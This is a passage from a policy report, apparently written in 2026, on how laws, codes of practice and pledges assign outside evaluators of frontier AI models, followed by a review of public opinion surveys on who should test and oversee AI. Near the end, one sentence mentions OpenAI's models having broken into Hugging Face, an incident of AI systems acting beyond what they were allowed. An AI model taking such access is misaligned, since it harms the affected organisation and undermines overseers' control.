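- **Legal protection.** A promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope, a procedure for court demands, and an explicit statement that confidentiality doesn't override whistleblowing rights.
- **Response.** A named senior employee who must answer each recommendation by a set date, and a direct route to the board if the answer is inadequate.
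- **Withdrawal.** A notice period before the company can end access, and the evaluator's right to announce the withdrawal and publish what it has found so far.

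## How laws assign the evaluator's role

A company can decline to sign an evaluation agreement or let one lapse. In 2026, a few legislators took that choice away. Their laws and bills differ on whether outside evaluation is compulsory, who approves the evaluator, how often evaluations happen and what happens after a bad result.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Is outside evaluation compulsory? | Who approves the evaluator | How often |
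|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Yes | Nobody; the developer applies the law's criteria | Yearly |
| EU code of practice | In force | For signatories, with two exceptions | Nobody; the developer applies the code's criteria | For each new model |
| California SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | No, only disclosure | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; starts in January 2027 | No, only disclosure | – | – |
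| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law; the state is to set criteria by 2028 | No | A state agency | When someone hires one |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot scheme | No | Department of Consumer Protection | When someone hires one |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes | CAISI (now CAISSI) | Twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Yes | Commerce Department | Twice a year |

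### Illinois: a yearly audit of the company's own rules

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some companies to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The requirement covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the computing power at which EU regulators presume a systemic risk. These companies must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material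 risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with one section of the Act, which covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models, and the company's public statements about risk. That section requires the company to follow its own framework, but it doesn't define how much danger is too much. If a company promised in its framework that its filters would stop 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, an auditor who found that they stopped 90% would have to report a deviation. If the company had promised only "appropriate" filters, it might pass with the same result. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, though it partly counters this by requiring them to publish and justify any important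 change to the framework within 30 days.

The company chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define that phrase, which clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer. A court may have to decide whether it also rules out Accenture, which sells services built on Claude. The ban on payment by result removes the most direct pressure on an auditor, but one that reports problems can still lose next year's contract.

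Nobody licenses the auditors, but they must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier safety. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said he was comfortable with the requirement because both small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to Rewind 93.5. He is probably right about compliance audits, which resemble what accountants already do, but the claim would be more doubtful if the work included testing a model's knowledge of virology.

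The Act is stronger on access. The company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. The company can require the auditor to read the material on its premises and take no copies.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe what it removed and why as far as secrecy allows. It must also send the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the full version. The attorney general might still obtain one during an investigation, and the Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom of information requests. The lack of an explicit right to the full report is the law's most serious gap, because a regulator that starts with the same redacted copy as the public has little chance of noticing what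 a company left out.

An unfavorable audit does not stop a release. If it shows that the company broke its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. The larger penalty is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers and a far smaller share for the largest. Companies will probably worry more about the embarrassment of a published failure than about the fine.

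### The EU: an outside test of each model

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with models more directly. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

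The *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose text is available from the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. This requirement has two exceptions.

A company can skip the outside test if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless increases. It must also introduce no materially different way of causing harm and have no known change that would materially increase the risk. This exemption sensibly avoids retesting minor variants, and a real advance in capability wouldn't qualify. Its weak point is the choice of reference, because a model that was on the market before the code appeared in July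 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the code's full risk assessment, provided the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The other exception applies if the company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The company must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must take the missing evidence into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Without this exception, a shortage of evaluators could block a harmless model. But a company that offers poor terms may attract no applicants and then rely on the exception. The AI Office should therefore ask for the terms of the call as well as proof that the company made one.

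The shortage could get worse. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission narrowed the rules.

Under the code, evaluators should get enough time, which it puts at 20 business days for most tests, and access, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The company can't store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, which helps to keep test questions secret. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, object that the code calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. The code does list examples, such as access to the model's written reasoning, but the company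 initially decides which of them a particular test needs.

Its criteria for a qualified evaluator cover expertise, information security and confidentiality, and leave out financial ties. On money, the Illinois law is stricter.

The EU has the better arrangement for reporting. The company must give the AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. It must attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and explain why it chose those evaluators and whether their findings influenced its decision. For its most capable models, it must usually update the report every six months.

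After a bad result, a signatory must decide whether the risk is still acceptable under its own published criteria. If it isn't, the company must reduce the risk before going ahead, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The outside evaluator has no veto, but the AI Office can read the company's reasoning, demand to run its own tests on the model, and propose a fine many times larger than the maximum in Illinois.

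### California and New York: disclosure without an audit

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law all use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit of any of this.

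Disclosure still helps evaluators. A published framework gives auditors something to audit against, and employees and journalists can compare it with what the company does. But outsiders can make that comparison only where they can see the company's conduct.

Disclosure laws can also take effect sooner, because they don't require a profession of qualified auditors. California's law took effect in January 2026, two years before the first compulsory audits in Illinois.

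### Licences that nobody has to use

In September 2026 California also passed two laws about evaluators. SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. Auditors must register by 2029, Kalkar and colleagues report.

Under the final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), an applicant proposes its own tests and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant is good enough. The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Descriptions of the bill often rely on earlier drafts. One draft would have created a commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the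 California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but lawmakers dropped the commission.

SB 813 covers independence more broadly than the Illinois law. An IVO can take payment at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the company can't control the IVO's conclusions. The agency must consider whether financial relationships affect the IVO's judgement, so it could turn down a firm like Accenture without proving that it owned a stake in a developer. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an IVO over conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses.

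The law expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO. Its supporters call it a voluntary framework, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, presents it as California taking the lead because Washington is "unable or unwilling". Licensing can still be useful without a duty to hire, because a hospital or an insurer could insist on a report from a designated IVO without having to judge the evaluator itself. But a developer that expects a bad report can choose not to hire an IVO.

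Connecticut is trying the idea on a smaller scale. HB 5222, a broad bill passed in May, lets the state select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. If the state has two IVOs assess the same system, the pilot could show whether they reach the same verdict under common standards. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether IVOs would work, in a bill that Kalkar and colleagues cite as HB 797 and DLA Piper cites as SB 384. An Ohio bill, HB 628, would offer evaluators a voluntary licence that the attorney general could revoke if an evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

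Illinois requires companies to get an audit but nobody vets the auditor beforehand, while California vets evaluators but doesn't require companies to use them. A state could fill both gaps by requiring a yearly audit from a designated independent verification organization (IVO). The timing would be awkward at first, because California's deadline for publishing its criteria is the day the Illinois requirement begins.

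### The federal bills

Two proposals in Congress would require assessments and also license the assessors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) license the IVOs that large developers hire. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would require assessments by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department. Kalkar and colleagues report that both provide for two assessments a year. Neither is law, and their sponsors will have to start again if Congress doesn't pass them before its session ends in early January.

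Six months is a better interval than a year for examining models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra by the start of December, so a yearly audit could miss a whole generation of models. A yearly audit would better suit a company's procedures, which change more slowly. The EU links tests to new models, which avoids missing released models between audits, but a fixed schedule also catches risks from models that a company keeps for internal use. A good law could use both approaches.

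Federal licensing would give every state the same list of evaluators, but it would also give the Commerce Department influence over who can criticise AI companies. The department stopped its own centre from publishing reports on American models, and it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. An administration could refuse a licence to an evaluator it disliked, or threaten to withdraw one. Congress could limit this by setting the licensing criteria in law, requiring written reasons for decisions and letting evaluators appeal to a court.

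Anthropic privately circulated a third proposal, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence. This would remove political control over who can be an evaluator, but also the check on whether evaluators are competent and independent.

The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues describe the threshold as a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. These numbers are close to those in the Illinois law, but the word "imminent" is an important difference. A model might make a biological attack possible months before anyone attempted one, and thousands of people could have used the model by the time the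 danger was imminent. Requiring the government to convince a judge is a better idea, since it would protect companies from unexplained orders like the one Anthropic received in June. Congress could keep that requirement but ask for proof of a serious risk instead of an imminent one.

Anthropic's draft and the Great American AI Act would both override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite its wording on this, which it called "not precise enough". Illinois lets a developer comply with its law by following a federal one, but only if the federal rules include independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The voluntary model review under Executive Order 14409 wouldn't meet that condition. Congress could still override the Illinois law with weaker rules.

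### Legal protection for verified companies

Lawmakers who don't want to force companies to hire evaluators can reward them for doing so. The most valuable reward is protection from lawsuits.

Someone who sues a developer for negligence normally has to show that it failed to take reasonable care. An early version of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made this harder. If an approved private body had certified the model at the time of the injury, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person produced evidence to overturn that presumption. California dropped this presumption, and under the final law the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Connecticut offers verified companies what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

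The case for protection starts with the fact that an honest audit produces a written record of a company's faults. Cooley warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and that a report could give regulators a roadmap. A company that avoids audits has no such record, so without some protection the law can punish the companies that look hardest for problems. Protection also gives companies a reason to volunteer, and it rewards them for meeting a known standard before courts have decided what reasonable care means for frontier AI.

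The case against reducing damages for certified developers is that people harmed by their models may bear the cost. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million in damages over a model's lifetime, and certification would reduce that by 10%. The developer would save $5 million, so it would be willing to pay $2 million for the audit. But unless the audit also prevents some injuries, the $5 million comes from people the model has hurt, who didn't choose the auditor and may never have used the model.

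Protection also makes a lenient certificate more valuable, so developers would have more reason to shop among IVOs, as banks did among rating agencies. The certificate might also be out of date. If a company changed the model in March, an audit from January would be weak evidence about the model involved in an injury in April. And a developer that already had protection would have less reason to fix a danger that the standard didn't cover.

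The objections are stronger as long as companies choose their own evaluators and there are no agreed tests. California's final wording handles the problem well because a judge or jury can give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one. A legislature that wants to offer more protection should limit it to the version the evaluator tested, withdraw it if the company hid evidence, and offer it only where someone other than the company chose the evaluator. The federal clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposed could choose the evaluators.

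Companies that join the EU's code get a milder benefit. The Commission promises them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty in their dealings with the regulator, but joining doesn't reduce what an injured person can claim.

The Great American AI Act would give evaluators (IVOs) immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. A small nonprofit might otherwise refuse the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt it. But the immunity would also cover careless auditors, removing one of the few pressures on them that doesn't come from the client. A cap on damages or compulsory insurance would keep small evaluators in business while still holding them liable for carelessness.

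### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

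The Paris Call's phrase "where appropriate" is nearly the same wording that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use in their own policies, so the Call adds little to what Anthropic had already promised. A signatory can decide that testing isn't appropriate without having to explain why. The EU's code is firmer. It also allows companies to skip outside tests, but it lists the acceptable reasons, and a company that uses one must justify it to a regulator.

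Voluntary pledges can take effect faster than laws. The companies in the White House accord agreed to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, a year before the Illinois duty begins. A pledge can also apply across borders, which no state law can do by itself, and it lets companies try methods before legislators make them compulsory.

A company can make a pledge enforceable in Illinois by putting it in its published framework, because from 2028 a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty there. If OpenAI added its Paris promises to its framework, with a date and a named type of test, the attorney general could sue it for breaking them. Companies that intend to keep the promises they signed in Paris could do this without waiting for another law.

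## Which evaluators the public prefers

Lawmakers have begun to give outside evaluators a formal role, and most Americans seem to want this. When pollsters include independent experts among the choices, more people usually pick them than pick the government or the companies. People agree much less about whether to trust the government more than the companies. Several of the surveys also concern who should write the rules or run the systems, which are different jobs from testing.

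### Who should test AI and who should write the rules

The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 survey by the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with American strength in technology. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of US adults. One question asked who should conduct safety tests and evaluations of AI systems before release, and another asked who should create the rules for companies that develop AI. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report these answers:

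| | Should test AI before release | Should write the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 72% | – |
| The US government | 48% | 54% |
| Companies working together | – | 53% |
| Each company on its own | 37% | 16% |

The answers on testing add up to 157%, so people could choose more than one tester. At least 20% must have chosen both independent experts and the government, because those two shares add up to 120%. Many people apparently see independent testing as an addition to government testing, which is also how most serious proposals treat it.

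People were more than twice as willing to let each company test its own systems as to let it write its own rules. The distinction is sensible because a company can make its own rules easy to pass, but can still fail when it tests itself against someone else's. Support for the government was nearly the same for both jobs.

Almost everyone (97%) agreed that there should be rules for AI safety and security. When Gallup asked about priorities, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted faster development even with fewer rules. Gallup and SCSP surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. According to Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), the share who called themselves knowledgeable about AI had risen from 60% to 68%, but trust in the technology was still low.

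People outside the United States also support outside testing. In 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, had the pollster Deltapoll ask people in nine countries how far they agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to make sure it is safe. Most agreed in every country, from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. Unlike Gallup's question, this one didn't mention any other tester.

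### Who should run the most capable systems

Americans seem less sure who should control advanced AI. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the results to match the national population. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% rated it 10.

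RAND then asked, as increasingly capable systems are developed, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" People could pick only one answer from a list in random order:

- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

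Sargent and colleagues treat people who chose "none of the above" as having no opinion. That is probably right for many of them, but some may have had firm views, because the list didn't include an independent expert body or an option to say that nobody should run such systems. The popularity of partnerships suggests that people are uneasy about one organisation having full control.

The result is consistent with Gallup's, because someone could trust a partnership to run a powerful model and still want independent experts to test it first.

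Sargent and colleagues also compared people who gave different answers, holding age, income, sex and several attitudes constant. They estimated the odds of choosing each arrangement over "none of the above", meaning the chance of the first answer divided by the chance of the second. For each extra point that people gave to the importance of monitoring, these odds rose by about 23% for a multinational partnership and about 12% for the US government, and fell by about 9% for private firms.

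Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14% and private firms by about 11%, but made no clear difference to the odds of choosing either partnership. The people who most want AI monitored therefore lean towards international arrangements, unlike those most concerned about China, who lean towards American ones. A politician who presents AI mainly as a race with China may unintentionally weaken support for an international evaluator.

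The odds of choosing a public-private partnership also varied with income and sex. They were almost three times as high for people in households earning at least $100,000 a year as for those in households earning less than $25,000, and about two and a half times as high for men as for women.

### Support for compulsory outside review

The survey company Verasight asked more specifically about compulsory checks in a self-funded poll of 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. The poll took place less than a week after the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, so AI safety was in the news.

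Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked how far people supported or opposed three regulations. There were four possible answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with no neutral one. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) gives the strength of support, and Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) gives the results by party:

| Proposal | Strongly support | Support in total | Democrats | Republicans |
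|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety test results for their most powerful systems | 55% | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Independent third parties must review those systems before deployment | 53% | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| The federal government may block a system found to pose a risk | 45% | 81% | 83% | 80% |

At least 70% of respondents must have supported both outside review and a government power to block a release. They don't seem to see third-party evaluators as a way to keep the government out. Verasight didn't mention any downsides to respondents, so the share who answered "strongly support" is a better guide to how many would still agree if a review delayed a product they wanted.

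The yearly audit in Illinois provides much less than these people say they want. The EU's code of practice comes closer.

In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University poll of adults published on 30 September, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Independent standards don't necessarily require an independent tester, though, since a company could test its own model against a standard that somebody else wrote.

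Quinnipiac's question about trust is better evidence of whether the public would accept companies grading themselves. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 29% had "not so much" and 45% had none at all. A company that graded itself against a good standard would still have to persuade the 74% with little or no trust that it had graded honestly. The poll came out the day after Trump and the companies signed their accord to "self-police".

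When Quinnipiac offered respondents four views on how fast American companies should develop AI, 30% said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 47% wanted the companies to slow down.

### Opinions of IVOs

*Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*, a report by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, found that 67% of the Americans asked had a positive impression of the idea and 17% had a negative one. The report draws on a national survey and on focus groups in individual states.

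Most people probably knew little about IVOs before Fathom described them, so their impressions depended heavily on the description. Fathom defines an IVO in attractive terms, as an "independent, expert-led" organisation that checks whether AI systems meet safety and accountability criteria. A description that mentioned auditors competing for the business of the companies they check might have received less support. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations, so it has no obvious financial stake in the result, but it was testing a proposal that it advocates.

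Fathom's plan and California's law both let companies choose whether to seek verification, but Verasight's respondents supported making outside review compulsory. The 67% who like IVOs may therefore also want companies to be required to use them, so their answer shouldn't be read as support for voluntary verification.

In another survey, Fathom (2025) interviewed 2,036 people between 28 August and 4 September 2025. 56% trusted independent subject matter experts to govern AI, compared with 50% for technology companies and 35% for the federal government. These answers don't depend on people having an opinion of a new institution. Only 43% were confident that government and technology companies could work together effectively to regulate AI, so the popularity of partnerships in RAND's survey may show that people like the idea of shared control more than they expect it to work.

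In Fathom's next survey, people still trusted independent experts and nonprofits more than politicians or technology companies to set limits on AI, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Forbes Tate Partners interviewed 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February 2026. Fathom wanted to find out whether people would still support their principles when these involved trade-offs. Respondents first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then reconsidered some of them with a drawback stated, and finally chose between competing principles. Fathom's *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* describes a question about verification "even if it slows innovation".

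### Governments compared with companies

The surveys disagree about whether people prefer the government to the companies:

| Survey | Subject of the question | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | Who should test AI before release | 48% | 37% |
| Fathom, 2025 | Whom people trust to govern AI | 35% | 50% |
| Verasight | Whom people trust more to decide whether a model is safe | 30% | 14% |
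| Verasight | Who should have the final say in a safety dispute | 49% | 15% |

Verasight's question about deciding whether a model is safe named Anthropic as the company, and 56% of respondents said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. On the question about the final say, 35% were unsure. The government therefore had a large lead among people who took a side, but it didn't have a majority of all respondents on either question.

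Companies did better only in Fathom's result. One possible reason is that "tech companies" includes firms whose phones and search engines people have used happily for years, while the other questions are about AI developers or a particular safety decision. Fathom also asked about governing AI in general. The questions about testing and judging a model are more relevant to choosing an evaluator, and the government did better on those.

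People may also want the government to have a role even if they dislike how it is performing. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the US government to make sure AI stays under human control, while 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Low trust in the federal government is therefore weak evidence that people want it to leave AI alone, and may be better evidence that they also want someone to check its work.

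Many people are suspicious of AI companies' motives. Verasight asked about the regulations that these companies have proposed for their own industry. Only 9% of respondents thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public, while 43% thought they mainly wanted to benefit themselves by shaping the rules and blocking competition. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% weren't sure. A developer that designs its own audit scheme should expect similar doubts, even if the scheme is good.

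### When people can choose only one

People agree less when they have to pick one overseer from a long list. Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies what the public expects of companies, surveyed 1,000 US adults online on 18 August 2026 about who should monitor AI safety. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports no consensus. The most popular choice, a federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), got 23%. Another 18% chose an industry coalition of AI technology leaders, 13% chose an international board of industry experts, and 20% weren't sure.

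Just Capital says these figures describe people who use AI every day, but its own comparison puts the coalition's share at 18% among all adults and 29% among daily users, so the figures probably describe all adults. The sample wasn't random, so nobody can calculate its margin of error.

Eleven percent chose a fourth option, an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress. If the figures do describe all adults, 42% chose one of the three industry bodies, far more than chose the federal agency. Gallup found something similar. More than half of its respondents wanted companies to write rules together, and few wanted each company to write its own. These results seem odd given the widespread distrust of AI companies' leaders, but people may expect competitors to monitor each other. Musk's proposal for peer review among developers is based on the same hope.

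Daily users were more favourable to industry. 29% chose the coalition and 18% chose the association overseen by Congress. But they seem to trust the industry's expertise more than its pace, since 78% also supported pausing or slowing development to allow more careful evaluation of each new model, compared with 72% of all adults.

Respondents favour scientific organisations when surveys offer them as an option. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked US adults who should determine the development of AI as capable as human experts, and of AI more capable than any human. In both cases the top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, with the companies developing the technology fourth. Deciding whether to build a system goes well beyond testing it, but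 the top choices again included both public authorities and experts from outside the industry.

### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. This shows how much each feature matters to people, which is harder to learn from polls that ask about one proposal at a time. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, with at least 2,000 people in each country.

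Every proposal had three features:

- its purpose, which was either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation
- who would develop the regulation, either government authorities or technology firms
- whether it would apply nationally or internationally

One pair might compare a national safety rule developed by a government with an international innovation rule developed by technology firms. Each person saw nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and war. For each pair, people picked the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7.

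Lundgren and Tallberg then calculated how often people chose proposals with each feature, known as the marginal mean. Purpose mattered most, with people choosing safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They also preferred government authorities to technology firms and international rules to national ones, but only by about three points in each case. Even the less popular features had average ratings above the middle of the scale.

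The preference for government also depended on where people lived:

| Country | Government or technology firms | National or international rules |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Government | National |
| Germany | Government | International |
| India | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Government | International |
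| United States | Government | No clear preference |

People in China had the strongest preference for government evaluators. China was the only country where the preference for safety over innovation wasn't statistically significant, although it ran in the same direction as elsewhere. Lundgren and Tallberg link the results in Brazil and South Africa to earlier research that found people more open to private alternatives where the state is less able to govern complex technology. If that explains the results, a government evaluator in those countries might have to prove its competence before people would prefer it.

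Preferences also varied by field of use. People preferred government authority for policing and war but had no clear preference for workplace uses, except in Brazil and South Africa, where they slightly preferred firms. If public acceptance is the aim, a tool that screens job applicants may therefore need a different arrangement from a military system.

About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, which told them to ignore a question about news sources and tick two particular answers. When Lundgren and Tallberg left these people out, the preferences became only slightly stronger. The order of the questions had more influence on the preference for government, which was weaker in the first set of choices people saw than in the later ones.

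Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasizes innovation, private authority and national freedom of action, fits public preferences worst, even among Americans. They recommend stronger public oversight and a greater focus on safety. The case for safety is much stronger, because the preference for it is about four times as large as the preference for public oversight and holds in all seven countries. The preference for public oversight is small on average and holds in four of them.

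The experiment provides even less evidence about support for outside auditors, because people had to choose between governments and technology firms and could not pick a university laboratory, METR or a licensed IVO. They were also choosing who would develop the regulation. A British respondent who picked the government might have been happy for it to write the rules and for independent experts to do the testing, as Gallup's results suggest many Americans would be.

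### Differences by party, age and view of risk

Democrats and Republicans in the US differ little on who should evaluate AI safety. Verasight found a gap of only four points on independent review. It also found that 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans would give the government the final say in a safety dispute, even though a Republican president was in office and his administration was fighting Anthropic. The figure for all adults was 49%, so people outside the two parties must have been less willing to do so.

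Republicans and Democrats differ more when the question names the two sides of that dispute, the government and Anthropic. Among Republicans, 38% trusted the government more to judge whether a model was safe, and 9% trusted Anthropic more. Among all adults, the figures were 30% and 14%. Democrats also trusted the government more than Anthropic, which suggests that even many of the president's opponents don't want a company to judge its own model.

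Other polls find that both parties support safety rules but disagree somewhat about how urgent they are. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards. In Gallup's survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to maintain safety rules even if that meant slower development. The parties differed more in the AP-NORC poll, where about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said that AI was moving too fast. A politician could therefore win Republican support for independent testing more easily than for a slowdown.

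Lundgren and Tallberg had expected people on the left to prefer government authority more strongly, but ideology also made only a modest difference in the seven-country experiment. Trust predicted preferences better. People with more confidence in their national government preferred it more strongly, and people with more confidence in technology companies preferred the government less strongly. Even those who trusted the companies slightly preferred the government.

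Age affects the size of the majority more than which side it takes. Verasight found that 94% of people aged 65 or over supported independent review, compared with 84% of people under 30. The youngest group was the most willing to give the government the final say, at 58%, partly because fewer of them were unsure.

People who saw AI as a risk put more weight on safety, as did people who found its effects unpredictable. But seeing AI as a risk had less effect on whether they preferred governments or firms. RAND did find, however, that people who cared more about monitoring were less likely to trust private firms to run advanced AI. A frightening incident would therefore probably increase demand for testing, but it might not settle who should do it.

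### The public and practitioners

In an exploratory analysis, Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people with none of these. The effect of government authority on people's choices was 8.6 percentage points higher in the first group, while the effect of a safety purpose was 8.5 points lower. People who answered three factual questions about AI correctly also preferred government more strongly than others did.

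Most of these people don't work on AI, but they resemble the officials and executives who write AI policy. If those officials and executives assume the public thinks like their colleagues, they may overestimate public support for government authority and underestimate how much the public cares about safety.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed national security practitioners and policymakers, who are closer to the work than the public. According to IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the survey began on 30 April 2026, soon after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to a small group of partners, and ended just before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, one respondent complained that policymakers depend on industry voices and have "no independent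 capacity for evaluation".

That is one person's opinion, but it fits the troubles of the American government's testing centre. It also points to a practical problem with the public's preference for independent experts, since practitioners have to find enough of them and people answering Gallup's question don't have to consider whether enough exist.

Practitioners also disagree about who counts as independent, as the dispute over METR's ties showed. To most people, "independent experts" probably means scientists with no connection to the company. The 72% who want such experts to test AI haven't taken a side in that dispute, and some might change their minds if they knew about it.

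The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and, separately, a group of American AI experts. Its report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found that the experts were much more enthusiastic about AI, but that both groups wanted more control over how it affects their own lives and worried that regulation would fall short.

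## What a survey can tell the designer of an evaluator

A survey showing that 72% of Americans want independent experts to test AI gives a lawmaker some reason to choose them, but doesn't settle the choice. Public preference only partly justifies choosing an evaluator, and the survey only partly measured the preference the lawmaker cares about.

### Why public preference matters

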